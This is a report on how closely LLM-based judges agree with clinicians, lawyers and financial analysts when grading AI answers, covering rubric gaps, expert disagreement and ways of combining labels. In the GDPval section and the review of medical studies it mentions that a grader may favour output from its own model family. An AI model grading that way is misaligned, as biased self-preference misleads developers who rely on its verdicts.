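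A written criterion can also fail to specify how to score important cases. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o apply the same six criteria to four models' answers about 40 vascular cases. The two judges' scores agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.153. Some answers addressed the wrong patient's case. Claude tended to give these partial credit for good clinical reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost none. As a result, Claude gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, which often mixed up the cases, 431 out of 480, while GPT-4o gave it 273.

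No clinicians scored the answers, so the experiment doesn't show which judge was right. But two judges that differ this much can't both closely match the same clinicians. The clinician who writes the rubric could decide which scoring is right by adding a sentence on how to score an answer that addresses the wrong case.

### What a pooled average hides

A judge's average agreement with clinicians can be high even when the judge is unreliable on the criteria that matter most for safety. Suppose it matches clinicians on 98% of verdicts for eight simple rubric criteria, such as whether the answer states a dose, but on only 60% for two criteria about omissions and harm. Its average agreement across the ten criteria is 90.4%. Adding more simple criteria would raise that average without improving the judge.

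For the German nursing summaries, the best judge had a Gwet's agreement coefficient of 0.86 with the clinicians, averaged over all the criteria. Agreement was above 0.9 for every judge on whether a summary was comprehensible and well organised, but no higher than 0.68 for any judge on whether it was accurate.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o was harsher than the clinicians' consensus in 25 ratings and more lenient in 25, so it appeared unbiased overall. But it tended to be too harsh when rating whether chatbots directed users to human help (10 ratings too harsh and four too lenient), and somewhat too lenient when rating whether they asked about suicidal thoughts (five too harsh and eight too lenient). These counts are small, but a developer who saw only the overall balance would have no reason to investigate either tendency.

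Measured agreement can depend even more on which human verdict the judge is compared with. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%. Reporting only the first figure would make the judge look far more dependable than it was.

A useful validation report would give separate results for each criterion, including the judge's sensitivity to serious errors and the direction of its mistakes. It would also show how closely individual clinicians agree with the consensus of their colleagues on the same items. Serious errors are often rare, so measuring the judge's sensitivity to them requires more expert labels. Collaco and colleagues had 1,285 exchanges, but the assistant mishandled a question outside its scope in only 33. The judge caught 28 of these,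 or 85%, and the true rate could plausibly lie between 73% and 97%.

### How often medical studies check their judges

Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 medical studies that used an LLM judge, published up to January 2026, and found that 13 of them, about 27%, involved no human experts. The other 36 used a median of three experts. Some of these 36 did not validate their judge in the strict sense, because their experts only looked over a sample of its verdicts afterwards and did not compare them item by item with their own.

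The larger review by Li, Li and colleagues covers 134 studies. It reports a median agreement rate of 83% across 13 of them and a median Cohen's kappa of 0.78 across ten. Other studies validated their judges with different measures. The medians are a poor guide to how an untested judge would perform, because researchers who compare their judge with experts may have designed it more carefully, and studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published.

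Checks for known biases are rarer than checks against experts. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, but only two tested whether a judge favoured its own output. Three tested whether the order of the answers mattered, though this was less of a concern in most studies because their judges scored one answer at a time. None tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed the same over time, although a model update can change them.

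## How closely automated judges match lawyers and finance professionals

In several studies of law and finance, LLM judges agree with professionals about as often as the professionals agree with each other. In most of these studies, the task is to decide whether an answer meets an existing criterion. Researchers have tested LLM judges much less on the decisions that clients pay professionals for, such as whether an argument would persuade a court or whether an investment suits a particular person.

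### Applying criteria that professionals wrote

Scale AI, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, has published one of the largest sets of professional grading criteria, *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025). For this set, 182 professionals wrote 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law, with 19,356 weighted criteria in total. Contributors in law needed a law degree, and those in finance needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years of experience.

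One task is to explain how a bank can keep enough liquid assets after a shock in the bond market without a forced sale. The rubric gives ten points for at least three numerical warning signs, and seven for using the bank's secured borrowing in the right order. Counting three warning signs doesn't require knowing why a bank's treasurer would want them, so an automated judge can do it without that knowledge.

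Experts who had not written the task then reviewed the criteria and accepted 93.9% of them as well constructed, accurate and relevant. At that rate, they would reject about 1,200 criteria in the full set. The acceptance rate is also weak evidence that the criteria were complete, because the reviewers voted only on the ones they were given.

To choose a judge, Scale AI had two experts and three models grade answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks:

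| Grader | Average kappa with experts | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

The comparison is fair to the experts because each judge's figure is its average agreement with individual experts, not with their consensus. GPT-4.1 effectively ties with the experts, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1.

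However, the experts did not agree very closely. If the answers met about half of the criteria, a kappa of 0.589 means that the experts gave different verdicts about one time in five. The professionals in ProfBench reached 0.912 on similar work. Akyürek and colleagues also pooled law and finance, so the table does not show whether a judge was better in one field than the other.

This experiment tests whether a judge can apply an expert's criteria, so it doesn't show whether the judge could have written them. In the banking task, a professional had already decided that the answer needed warning signs, how many were enough, and which loans the bank should draw on first.

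### Judges compared with lawyers

Court judgments can also supply the grading criteria. Lee, On and colleagues built the Korean dataset LEGIT for *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) by having a model break judgments into the issues the court decided. The researchers corrected these issues by hand for the 300 test cases. In one case, an insurer had to pay only if a death resulted from a sudden, fortuitous and external accident, so one issue was whether the cause was external. The LLM judge checks whether an answer raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it.

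Seven licensed lawyers, divided into two groups that could not confer, graded answers to 44 of these problems. The two groups' scores agreed at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. Even the strongest automated judges, GPT and Gemini models, agreed less closely with the lawyers, at 0.62 to 0.74. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, reached 0.53, and its 4B version only 0.20, so a detailed rubric did not make up for a weak judge. Half of each score depends on the court's final order, which is relatively easy to compare, so agreement on the finer issues may be lower.

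In an issue-by-issue comparison, Gemini 2.0 Flash was more lenient than the lawyers. It tended to give credit when an answer mentioned a concept that was similar to the right one but legally different. The lawyers' instructions warned about such pairs. For example, Korean courts distinguish between dismissing a claim on procedural grounds and rejecting it on its merits, although an English speaker might use either verb for both.

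LEGIT contains only civil and administrative cases in which the law determines the outcome. The researchers removed cases that probably involved a judge's discretion, such as those about compensation for pain and suffering or the division of blame for an accident. Lawyers often have to estimate both when advising on a settlement.

In contract review, Enguehard and colleagues found that lawyers agreed with each other 11% more on correctness when they marked each assertion in an answer separately, as the automated judge does, than when they graded the whole answer on a five-point scale. Some of the disagreement between automated judges and lawyers may therefore come from the grading format rather than the law.

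On the German case solutions in *BenGER*, a GPT-5.4 mini judge agreed with blind reviewers on pass or fail at a kappa of 0.60. Its average score was almost identical to theirs, but its scores for individual solutions differed from theirs by an average of 2.7 grade points. German law schools use an 18-point scale on which four points is a pass, so a difference of that size can decide whether a student passes. The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a human grader, using the verdicts of the expert who had created the material as the standard. The judge passed this test for human-written solutions but not for model-written solutions, which are the kind a developer needs to grade.

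For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The automated judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.77 for verdict consistency, 0.63 for application of the law and 0.45 for consistency with the facts. On the one categorical measure, kappa was 0.452. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but researchers usually call a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 moderate.

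Automated judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests answers to questions about statutes, and its judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected about 97% of the answers that the raters considered wrong, but also 15% of those they considered right, often because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. The raters were two of the paper's authors, who worked from official answers and the relevant legal documents. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88, which fits the finding by Krumdick and colleagues that a good reference answer replaces much of the grader's own knowledge. A practising lawyer might still have rejected some of the vague answers, as the judge did.

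Some questions are hard to grade even for people with legal training. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), people who had passed China's legal qualification exam agreed with each other about the risk of litigation at a kappa of 0.613, but about how satisfied the parties would be at only 0.344. Several automated judges reached 0.229 to 0.358 on satisfaction. Those figures slightly overstate how closely the automated judges match the experts, because they measure agreement with the experts' majority vote.

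A low correlation with human scores reveals little about an automated judge when the human scores barely vary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) studied model-written analyses of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Automated judges' scores for comprehensiveness correlated with the human consensus at only 0.16 to 0.33, but the three human annotators had given nearly all the analyses similar scores. The average scores are more informative. On conciseness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored the analyses about half a point lower than the humans did on a five-point scale, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them almost half a point higher. A developer who switched from Claude to DeepSeek as the judge would see conciseness scores rise by about a point without any change in the analyses.

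### What makes legal answers hard to grade

The right answer to a legal question depends on the jurisdiction. A clause that stops an employee from joining a competitor is generally void in California but often enforceable in Florida. If the question does not name a state, an automated judge may accept an answer that is right in a different state. The tasks in PRBench cover 114 countries and territories, and Scale AI encouraged its experts to hint at the jurisdiction in the question, partly to make grading less subjective. Real clients often don't know they need to mention the jurisdiction.

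Legal authority can also lose its force. From 1984, under a Supreme Court decision known as *Chevron*, US courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. An answer that relies on it today is bad advice, even though the case is real and the quotation may be accurate. Current models can probably identify such a famous reversal. They are less likely to detect that an appeal court narrowed an obscure ruling last month, and the text of the old ruling will not mention it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated a decision. An automated judge without access to one has to rely on its training data. LEGIT has a related weakness, because its answers come from district court decisions, some of which higher courts may have reversed.

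A genuine citation may not support the claim it is cited for. Software can check whether a case exists, but someone has to read it to discover that the quoted sentence comes from a dissent or from the court's summary of the losing side's argument. Payzun and colleagues warn that confident references can raise an automated judge's scores even when the citations are invented.

Comparing citations with a reference answer causes the opposite problem, because an automated judge that accepted only the reference's citations would reject many valid ones. LEGIT reports at least 25 Supreme Court case numbers associated with the same rule about cancelling a debtor's transactions, while each judgment cited only one or two of them. The researchers could not easily verify citations another way, because Korean judgments are not freely available, so they left citation accuracy out of the score. The agreement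 between their automated judges and lawyers therefore does not show how well the automated judges assess citations.

Some legal questions have two defensible answers. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects grading in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. Three Thai bar examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 exam answers with the same official grading rules and reference answers. On the ten answers to two questions, the examiners agreed at an alpha of 0.75, and a panel of three leading models did equally well. On the five answers to the other question, the examiners' alpha fell to −0.34, which is worse than chance.

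The disputed question concerned the limits of a company director's authority. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but did not cite the decisive rule, the section that protects outsiders who deal with the company in good faith. The grading rules include no instructions for marking such answers. Two examiners gave them 6 to 8 out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Both views are reasonable. The client would have received the right advice, but a lawyer who can't name the rule may have been lucky and could get the next case wrong.

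Of the 26 models, 22 scored these answers in or near the range of the two more generous examiners, and three scored between that range and the strict examiner's. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came close to the strict examiner's scores, and not consistently. More capable models were no more likely to score strictly.

Across all 15 answers, the panel of three leading models had an alpha of 0.77, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The models had converged on one of two legitimate readings, so their higher alpha does not show that they were the more reliable graders. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that selecting a judge by its agreement with a human panel, the usual method, favours the majority's reading. The study had only three disputed answers and one strict examiner, too few to establish how common either reading is among Thai examiners.

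Agreement among automated judges on other legal benchmarks may have the same explanation. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), which sets magistrate-level tasks, four automated judges ranked the tested models almost identically, with a coefficient of concordance of 0.984 out of 1. The paper instead interprets this agreement as a sign that the judges were responding to real differences in quality.

### Judges compared with financial analysts

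Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample in *FinResearchBench II*. They took 104 questions that people had asked a financial research service and collected reports on each from ten AI products. Models then wrote yes-or-no criteria based on the reports. Three analysts, each with about ten years of experience, checked a sample of 4,052 report-criterion pairs, as did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

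On average, a model and an analyst agreed at a kappa of 0.694, while two analysts agreed at 0.622. As in PRBench, these figures compare individual raters. The paper's most prominent figure, 98.67% agreement, is less useful because it covers only the 2,867 items on which the three analysts were unanimous and so were the three models. It excludes the 29% of the sample that divided either group. On the full sample, the models' majority verdict matched the analysts' 90.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81.

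The judge's prompt contained the user's question, the report and all the criteria for that question, but no source documents. If a criterion required the report to explain a fall in net profit, an invented explanation could pass. Because models wrote the criteria from the reports, a risk missing from all ten products' reports was also unlikely to become a criterion.

Luan and colleagues then removed human experts from the process. They kept a criterion only if the three models agreed on it for all ten reports, which reduced 14,450 criteria to 3,687. They also dropped criteria that every product passed or every product failed, leaving 2,600. This makes scores consistent but favours criteria on which models readily agree. When one model repeated its grading three times, its verdict changed on 10% of criteria about insight and 7% of those about following instructions, so the filter probably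 removes a larger share of the insight criteria. The researchers acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible but not proven correct.

The paper was written mainly by employees of StepFun, an AI company, and its partner FinStep. Its ranking of ten products includes an unnamed "Internal System", which came fourth, just ahead of ChatGPT. The paper declares no competing interests.

*Judging AI with AI*, published by the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) in 2025, describes a simpler test in which one expert and an LLM judge graded the relevance of 100 chatbot answers. The judge's grade matched the expert's on 27 of the 30 answers the expert considered irrelevant and 44 of the 53 considered highly relevant, but on only nine of the 17 considered somewhat relevant. LSEG recommends improving the prompt or using two grades instead of three. Two grades would probably raise the agreement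 rate, but someone would still have to decide which partly relevant answers are good enough for a customer.

### What calculation can check in finance

A program can recompute a loan payment or a growth rate more reliably than an LLM judge can. Payzun and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Prometeia, recommend fixed rules for structured tasks, and expert review, rubrics or a carefully controlled LLM judge for open-ended ones. They report no agreement data of their own. The table applies this distinction to three common questions in finance:

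| Question | What a program can calculate | What a professional has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Is the investment suitable? | The share of the client's savings it would take up | Whether the client could afford a large loss and would tolerate one |
| Is the disclosure adequate? | Whether a required figure or warning appears | Whether a reader would understand the risk |
| Is the error material? | Its size as a percentage of profit | Whether it would matter to a reasonable investor |

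A numerical threshold is not enough to judge whether an accounting error is material. Accountants often use 5% of profit as a first test. But the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn in their guidance against relying on that figure alone, because a smaller error can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. A program that applied only the 5% rule would miss such an error.

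Suitability depends on facts about the client, which the judge may not have. One user question in FinResearchBench II asks which of two medical companies is more suitable for investment, without giving the investor's age, income or other holdings. Three analysts and three models could agree that a report meets every criterion without knowing whether the shares suit the person who asked.

PRBench has a separate category of criteria for risk and regulatory disclosure. But its agreement figures combine all categories, so readers cannot tell from them whether judges assess a risk warning as well as they assess a formula.

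Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from another company that sells expert data, includes a case in which an AI agent calculated correctly but gave incomplete advice. A client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly told her that she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains on either date. It did not tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, when she would no longer have lived there for two of the previous five years. If the sale fell through and finding another buyer took too long, she could lose the tax break. A grader that checked only the two dates she asked about would give the agent full marks.

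An application can also reach a correct answer through a faulty process. According to Payzun and colleagues, a financial application may consult the wrong source, ignore an access restriction or fail to refer a difficult case to a person, and still produce an answer that looks right. They recommend inspecting the documents it retrieved and the tools it used as well as the answer. This can be difficult at a bank because, as LSEG notes, confidentiality rules may limit the judge to part of the data behind an answer.

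### OpenAI's grader for professional work

OpenAI has tested an automated judge on work from many professions. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared work by models with work by people in 44 occupations, without being told which was which. The occupations include lawyers, accountants and auditors, financial and investment analysts, financial managers and personal financial advisers. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience created the tasks. OpenAI recruited additional experts for the grading, and each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI then built an automated grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

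OpenAI's grader agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, about five points less than the 70.8% rate at which the professionals agreed with each other. These rates should be compared with what a grader could score without reading the work. Picking winners at random would score 50%. Always choosing the human's work might score higher, because in the paper GPT-5's work won only 39% of its comparisons with human work, and GPT-4o's only 12.5%. Depending on how many comparisons ended in a tie, that rule could have scored about as well as OpenAI's grader.

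The published results do not separate lawyers or finance professionals from the other occupations. Separating them would not help much, because the public set has only five tasks per occupation, or 25 for the five occupations above. Patwardhan and colleagues report lower agreement on the work of OpenAI's own stronger models, which may mean that the grader is biased towards models from its own family. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not assess them reliably, and they do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

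A pairwise grader also doesn't record how bad the losing work was, so it counts a catastrophic contract and a slightly inferior one as the same loss. When other professionals re-examined comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in about 23% of ratings. They considered about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning the work would be harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used it.

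### Less evidence than in medicine, and more of it from vendors

Medicine has far more studies of this kind than law or finance. Li, Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies of automated judges in medicine, and one medical study can be larger than most of the legal evidence combined. Clinicians labelled 13,290 statements to validate VeriFact, while the Thai, Korean and German legal studies used 15, 44 and 45 answers. Finance has one large comparison, in FinResearchBench II, and its criteria came from models.

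The medical evidence also has gaps. *CQA-Eval* (2025) still described the evidence on automated judges of clinical answers as limited, and cited conflicting results. One earlier study found 75% agreement between experts and GPT-4o on correctness, well above what Szymanski and colleagues found for dietetics and mental health. Medical researchers also sometimes test their own products, as Spring Health's staff did. But hospitals have published detailed results that count against automated judges, including the German study in which substituting a judge changed more than half of the panel's ratings.

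Companies with a commercial interest produced much of the evidence in law and finance. Scale AI and Surge AI sell expert data, Robin AI sold contract software, and StepFun ranked its own system. One of the LEGIT researchers works for LBOX, whose database supplied the judgments. Good results also help to sell products. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) advertises a legal service by citing its first place on one benchmark and high marks on two others. One of those two was developed with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms.

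A commercial interest makes replication more important, though it does not make a result wrong, and OpenAI published an unflattering figure for its own grader. The Thai researchers have released the exam answers with the examiners' scores and comments, so anyone can check whether a newer judge still fails to match the strict examiner's reading.

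## Who counts as an expert, and what to do when experts disagree

How well an automated judge matches professionals depends on which professionals the developer asks. All three Thai bar examiners were qualified to grade the same exam, but a developer who had hired only the strict one would have rejected judges that the other two would have approved.

### Why a licence is not enough

A licence shows that someone once met a general standard, but grading usually requires narrower expertise. A dermatologist and a cardiologist may hold the same medical licence, but only the cardiologist regularly adjusts heart drugs. A Scottish solicitor should grade advice to a tenant in Glasgow, because English housing law is different. The expert must also know the language of the answers well enough to notice invented terms, like the Polish-English hybrids in the study of Polish medical exams. Recent practice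 matters too, since an American lawyer who retired before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 may still accept an answer that relies on it.

Experts who meet a sensible job description can still differ widely in their judgements. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Santos, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), eight physicians sorted 30 invented patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk. Three practised family medicine, three internal medicine and two cardiology. All eight had more than three years' experience and would have met a hiring requirement of three years, but their weighted kappas against the verdicts of three senior cardiologists ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, with a pooled figure of 0.52.

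With only 30 patients, each physician's kappa is imprecise, and none of the eight physicians was ever wrong by two categories. Some of the variation may also be avoidable. European guidelines provide a formula for most patients, and applying it to facts that AI models had extracted from the cases gave results that agreed with the senior cardiologists' at kappas of 0.85 to 0.90. Physicians who estimate risk without a calculator, as many do in practice, will differ more than physicians who use one. A developer could supply the calculator and briefly test each candidate on cases with known answers, which would be more informative than a CV.

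Seniority can also change the labels. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, had a senior ophthalmologist and a resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, rate the same 640 answers to questions from YouTube comments about eye problems. The two agreed on accuracy for 83.8% of the answers (kappa 0.664), and the senior ophthalmologist gave lower average scores for accuracy, completeness and empathy. With only one doctor at each level, the difference could come from temperament rather than experience.

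The automated judge in that study agreed with the senior ophthalmologist on accuracy at a kappa of 0.788, and seemed to match the specialist better than the resident did. But the specialist had also written the judge's reference answers, which gave the judge access to that specialist's standard. On completeness, the resident agreed more with the specialist (0.572) than the judge did (0.436). Developers can reduce the judge's advantage by having one expert write the references and another validate the judge.

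The evidence for matching experts by specialty is limited. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians and found no sign that grading within one's own specialty affected disagreement. However, they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician usually graded, and they consider the test too weak to rule out an effect. In addition, about 41% of the questions concerned family or internal medicine, where a narrow specialist may have little advantage.

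### Qualified experts who disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the eight five-point scales and practising on examples. The intraclass correlations between them still ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and researchers commonly consider values below 0.40 to be poor agreement.

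The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply made the chatbot's limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale. A colleague gave 170 replies a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging their grades of 4 and 2 gives a 3, which neither considered right.

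Across the scales, disagreement was greatest for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and smallest for replies about ADHD. The low correlations overstate the disagreement, though. Ratings deviated by only about half a point on average, and an intraclass correlation is low whenever the replies vary little in quality. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole profession.

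Legal work can divide annotators just as much. For *JUDGEBERT* (2025), five annotators assessed whether simplified legal sentences kept their original meaning, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10. Two regularly disagreed with the other three. The paper attributes the low agreement to the room for interpretation in the task. But the Korean lawyers who checked answers against specific issues from a court judgment reached 0.87, so lawyers can agree closely when the question is narrow enough.

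### Four causes of disagreement

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Developers can detect it with control items (answers with known verdicts, mixed in among the others) or by showing an expert the same answer twice, some weeks apart. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities gave the same diagnosis again only 53% of the time. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and removing the verdicts of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered that by only 0.06 percentage points, so those physicians were not the main cause. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how many of the disagreements were random slips.

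Control items must have verdicts that competent experts would not dispute. If one of the disputed Thai exam answers had been a control item, the strict examiner would have failed the check despite having a good reason for the low mark.

Experts also disagree when a criterion is vague, and the remedy is to rewrite it. For example, "responds appropriately to risk" leaves each clinician to decide what is appropriate, so a better criterion would be "asks directly whether the user is thinking about suicide". The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of a suicide-safety test in which 15 clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the criterion. In the later version, which used different rating categories, agreement reached an alpha of 0.77. The trials used different conversations and measures of agreement, so the improvement can't all be credited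 to the wording.

Even in the later version, the most common disagreement was between the two extremes. Bentley and colleagues report that in 27.5% of 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". Developers should investigate these cases before smaller differences.

Rewriting the annotation task does not always resolve disagreement between experts. When Enguehard and colleagues had lawyers mark each assertion separately, agreement on correctness improved but agreement on relevance stayed low. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), research assistants labeled types of argument in court decisions, and agreement on three types was still low after extensive pilot studies. The paper attributes this to legal theory being too abstract to settle how a particular passage should be classified.

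Missing facts are a third cause. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a pregnant woman. Physicians had separately tagged some of HealthBench's questions by type of uncertainty, which allowed Borgohain and Mariathas to compare them:

| Type of question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
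| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently found it easier to agree that medicine has no clear answer than to agree about a patient when details were missing. Developers can reduce this problem by showing experts the user's location, the date and any documents the application had. They should be careful about adding facts the application did not have, because the expert would then be grading with hindsight. If the application should have asked for a fact, whether it did so can be a separate criterion. More context will not eliminate disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of its variation.

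Any disagreement that remains may reflect a real division within the profession. The sign of such a division is that experts with the same facts and the same understanding of the criterion still give different verdicts, for reasons their colleagues respect. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to describe their clinical approach before they start, then recording that approach with each verdict. A developer can then report, for example, that a judge agrees with the strict psychiatrist on 40% of replies and with the lenient one on 85%, instead of reporting one average figure that describes neither psychiatrist.

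Separating the factual part of a dispute from the part about values also helps. The three psychiatrists disagree about whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI, but all three could probably agree on whether a given reply does. The developer can make the factual question a yes-or-no criterion, decide with a clinical lead how much it should count, and publish that decision.

### Turning several verdicts into one label

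Developers often need a single label per answer. The table compares four ways to produce one for 200 answers, assuming that any two experts give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 20% of them:

| Method | Expert work | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One principal expert | 200 verdicts | Whether other experts would agree |
| Majority vote of three | 600 verdicts | The minority's reasons, and errors that two experts share |
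| Three experts who discuss their differences | 600 verdicts and about 60 discussions | Whether people were persuaded or just gave way |
| Two experts, with a senior expert settling disputes | 440 verdicts | Errors that both of the original experts made |

hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide based on work with more than 30 companies, argues for one principal expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health assistant. This person gives each answer a pass or fail and writes a critique detailed enough for a new employee to understand. The verdicts follow one standard, and the developer can put the critiques into the judge's prompt as examples. The arrangement makes sense when one person is accountable for the advice anyway. But a developer who had hired one of the eight physicians in the cardiovascular study would not have known whether it was the one with a kappa of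 0.93 or the one with 0.15. Having a second expert label 50 of the 200 answers would give some warning.

A majority vote is quick because the experts never have to meet. It works best when their mistakes are unrelated. When the experts keep splitting the same way, as in *JUDGEBERT*, a vote would mostly overrule the same two people, and the final labels would not reflect their interpretation.

Discussion can correct slips and bring out facts that one expert overlooked. In the study by Santos and colleagues, the senior cardiologists first classified the 30 patients independently, disagreed on three, and resolved those by discussion. The paper reports the initial disagreement, so readers can see how much the discussion had to settle. But a resident may simply defer to a professor, and Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussions can end up measuring conformity. Experts should therefore record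 their own verdicts before they talk.

With senior adjudication, the most expensive expert reviews only the disputed answers. Innolitics, a consultancy for medical device companies, recommends lean arrangements like this and says that oversized panels and unnecessary meetings inflate costs. The weakness is that one person decides all the hard cases. In the study of judicial formalism, a specialist in legal argumentation settled every disagreement, including those over the three types of argument that the annotators could not reliably tell apart. An automated judge that matched the final labels for those types would have matched one specialist's reading of the theory.

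### Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights annotators by their estimated accuracy, even when nobody knows the correct verdicts. It starts by treating the majority verdict on each answer as provisionally correct. It then compares each annotator's verdicts with these to estimate the annotator's sensitivity and specificity. Next, it uses those estimates to recalculate the probability that each answer is bad, giving more weight to annotators who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

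If annotators err independently and are equally accurate on good and bad answers, the weight of a verdict is

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

An annotator who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85. One 95% annotator therefore outvotes two 70% annotators who both disagree with them. If half of all answers are bad, the more accurate annotator is right in about 78% of such cases.

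The method fails when most annotators share an error, because it estimates their accuracy only from their agreement with each other. Suppose four doctors and a pharmacist grade 100 answers. Sixty are good, 20 are obviously bad, and 20 recommend a dangerous combination of drugs that only the pharmacist recognises. All five agree on the first 80. On the other 20, the doctors outvote the pharmacist, so the method rates the doctors as perfect and the pharmacist as wrongly flagging 20 of 80 good answers, a specificity of 75%. In fact, the pharmacist made no mistakes and the doctors missed half of the bad answers.

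Including some dangerous combinations among the control items would expose the doctors' error. Asking anyone who flags an answer to write down why would also expose it, since a doctor can look up the combination in a minute. But no weighting can settle a real disagreement among experts. The method assumes that each answer has one correct verdict, so it would probably count the strict psychiatrist's standard as inaccuracy.

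### Whether disagreement makes expert labels worthless

Expert labels can still be better than other people's when experts disagree this much, but the disagreement limits how precisely a developer can test an automated judge. Suppose two equally accurate experts agree on 70% of pass-or-fail verdicts and their errors are independent. Each is then right about 82% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with either expert on only about 82% of answers.

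Disagreement among experts doesn't make lay labels better. On FinQA's financial calculations, crowd workers agreed with each other much less than professionals did and were wrong far more often. Even when lay annotators agree closely, they may all have missed the same omission.

High agreement can also mean that the task was too easy to reveal any differences. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave identical ratings for the legal language of model-written text 89% of the time, but their average ratings were 4.89 and 4.79 out of 5. Their agreement on texts they rated so highly does not show that they would agree on texts of doubtful quality.

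The objection is strongest where experts disagree about values. A psychiatrist has no special authority over how much independence a chatbot's users should have, and Jafari and colleagues point out that patients and carers may also have legitimate views. A developer can ask patients and carers about independence and still rely on psychiatrists to recognise a dangerous reply.

### What regulators expect

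The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, set out detailed expectations in January 2025 in draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It defines a reference standard as the best available representation of the truth about each case. If clinicians' evaluations determine that standard, the manufacturer should describe:

- how many clinicians took part and what their qualifications were
- what information they had and how they graded it
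- whether they could see each other's verdicts, and how the manufacturer settled disagreements
- how much the clinicians varied, and whether that is normal for the task

The guidance also calls for information about the uncertainty in the standard and recommends that annotators work independently. It does not specify how many experts to use. For one dental device that the agency cleared, three endodontists set the standard for 1,147 images by consensus, according to a summary by Innolitics.

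These are recommendations, and the guidance is not yet final. The final version is on the lower-priority list of an FDA agenda, although MedTech Dive reports that the head of the agency's device centre still plans to issue it. The guidance also would not apply to every medical chatbot, because the agency regulates only some health applications of AI as devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

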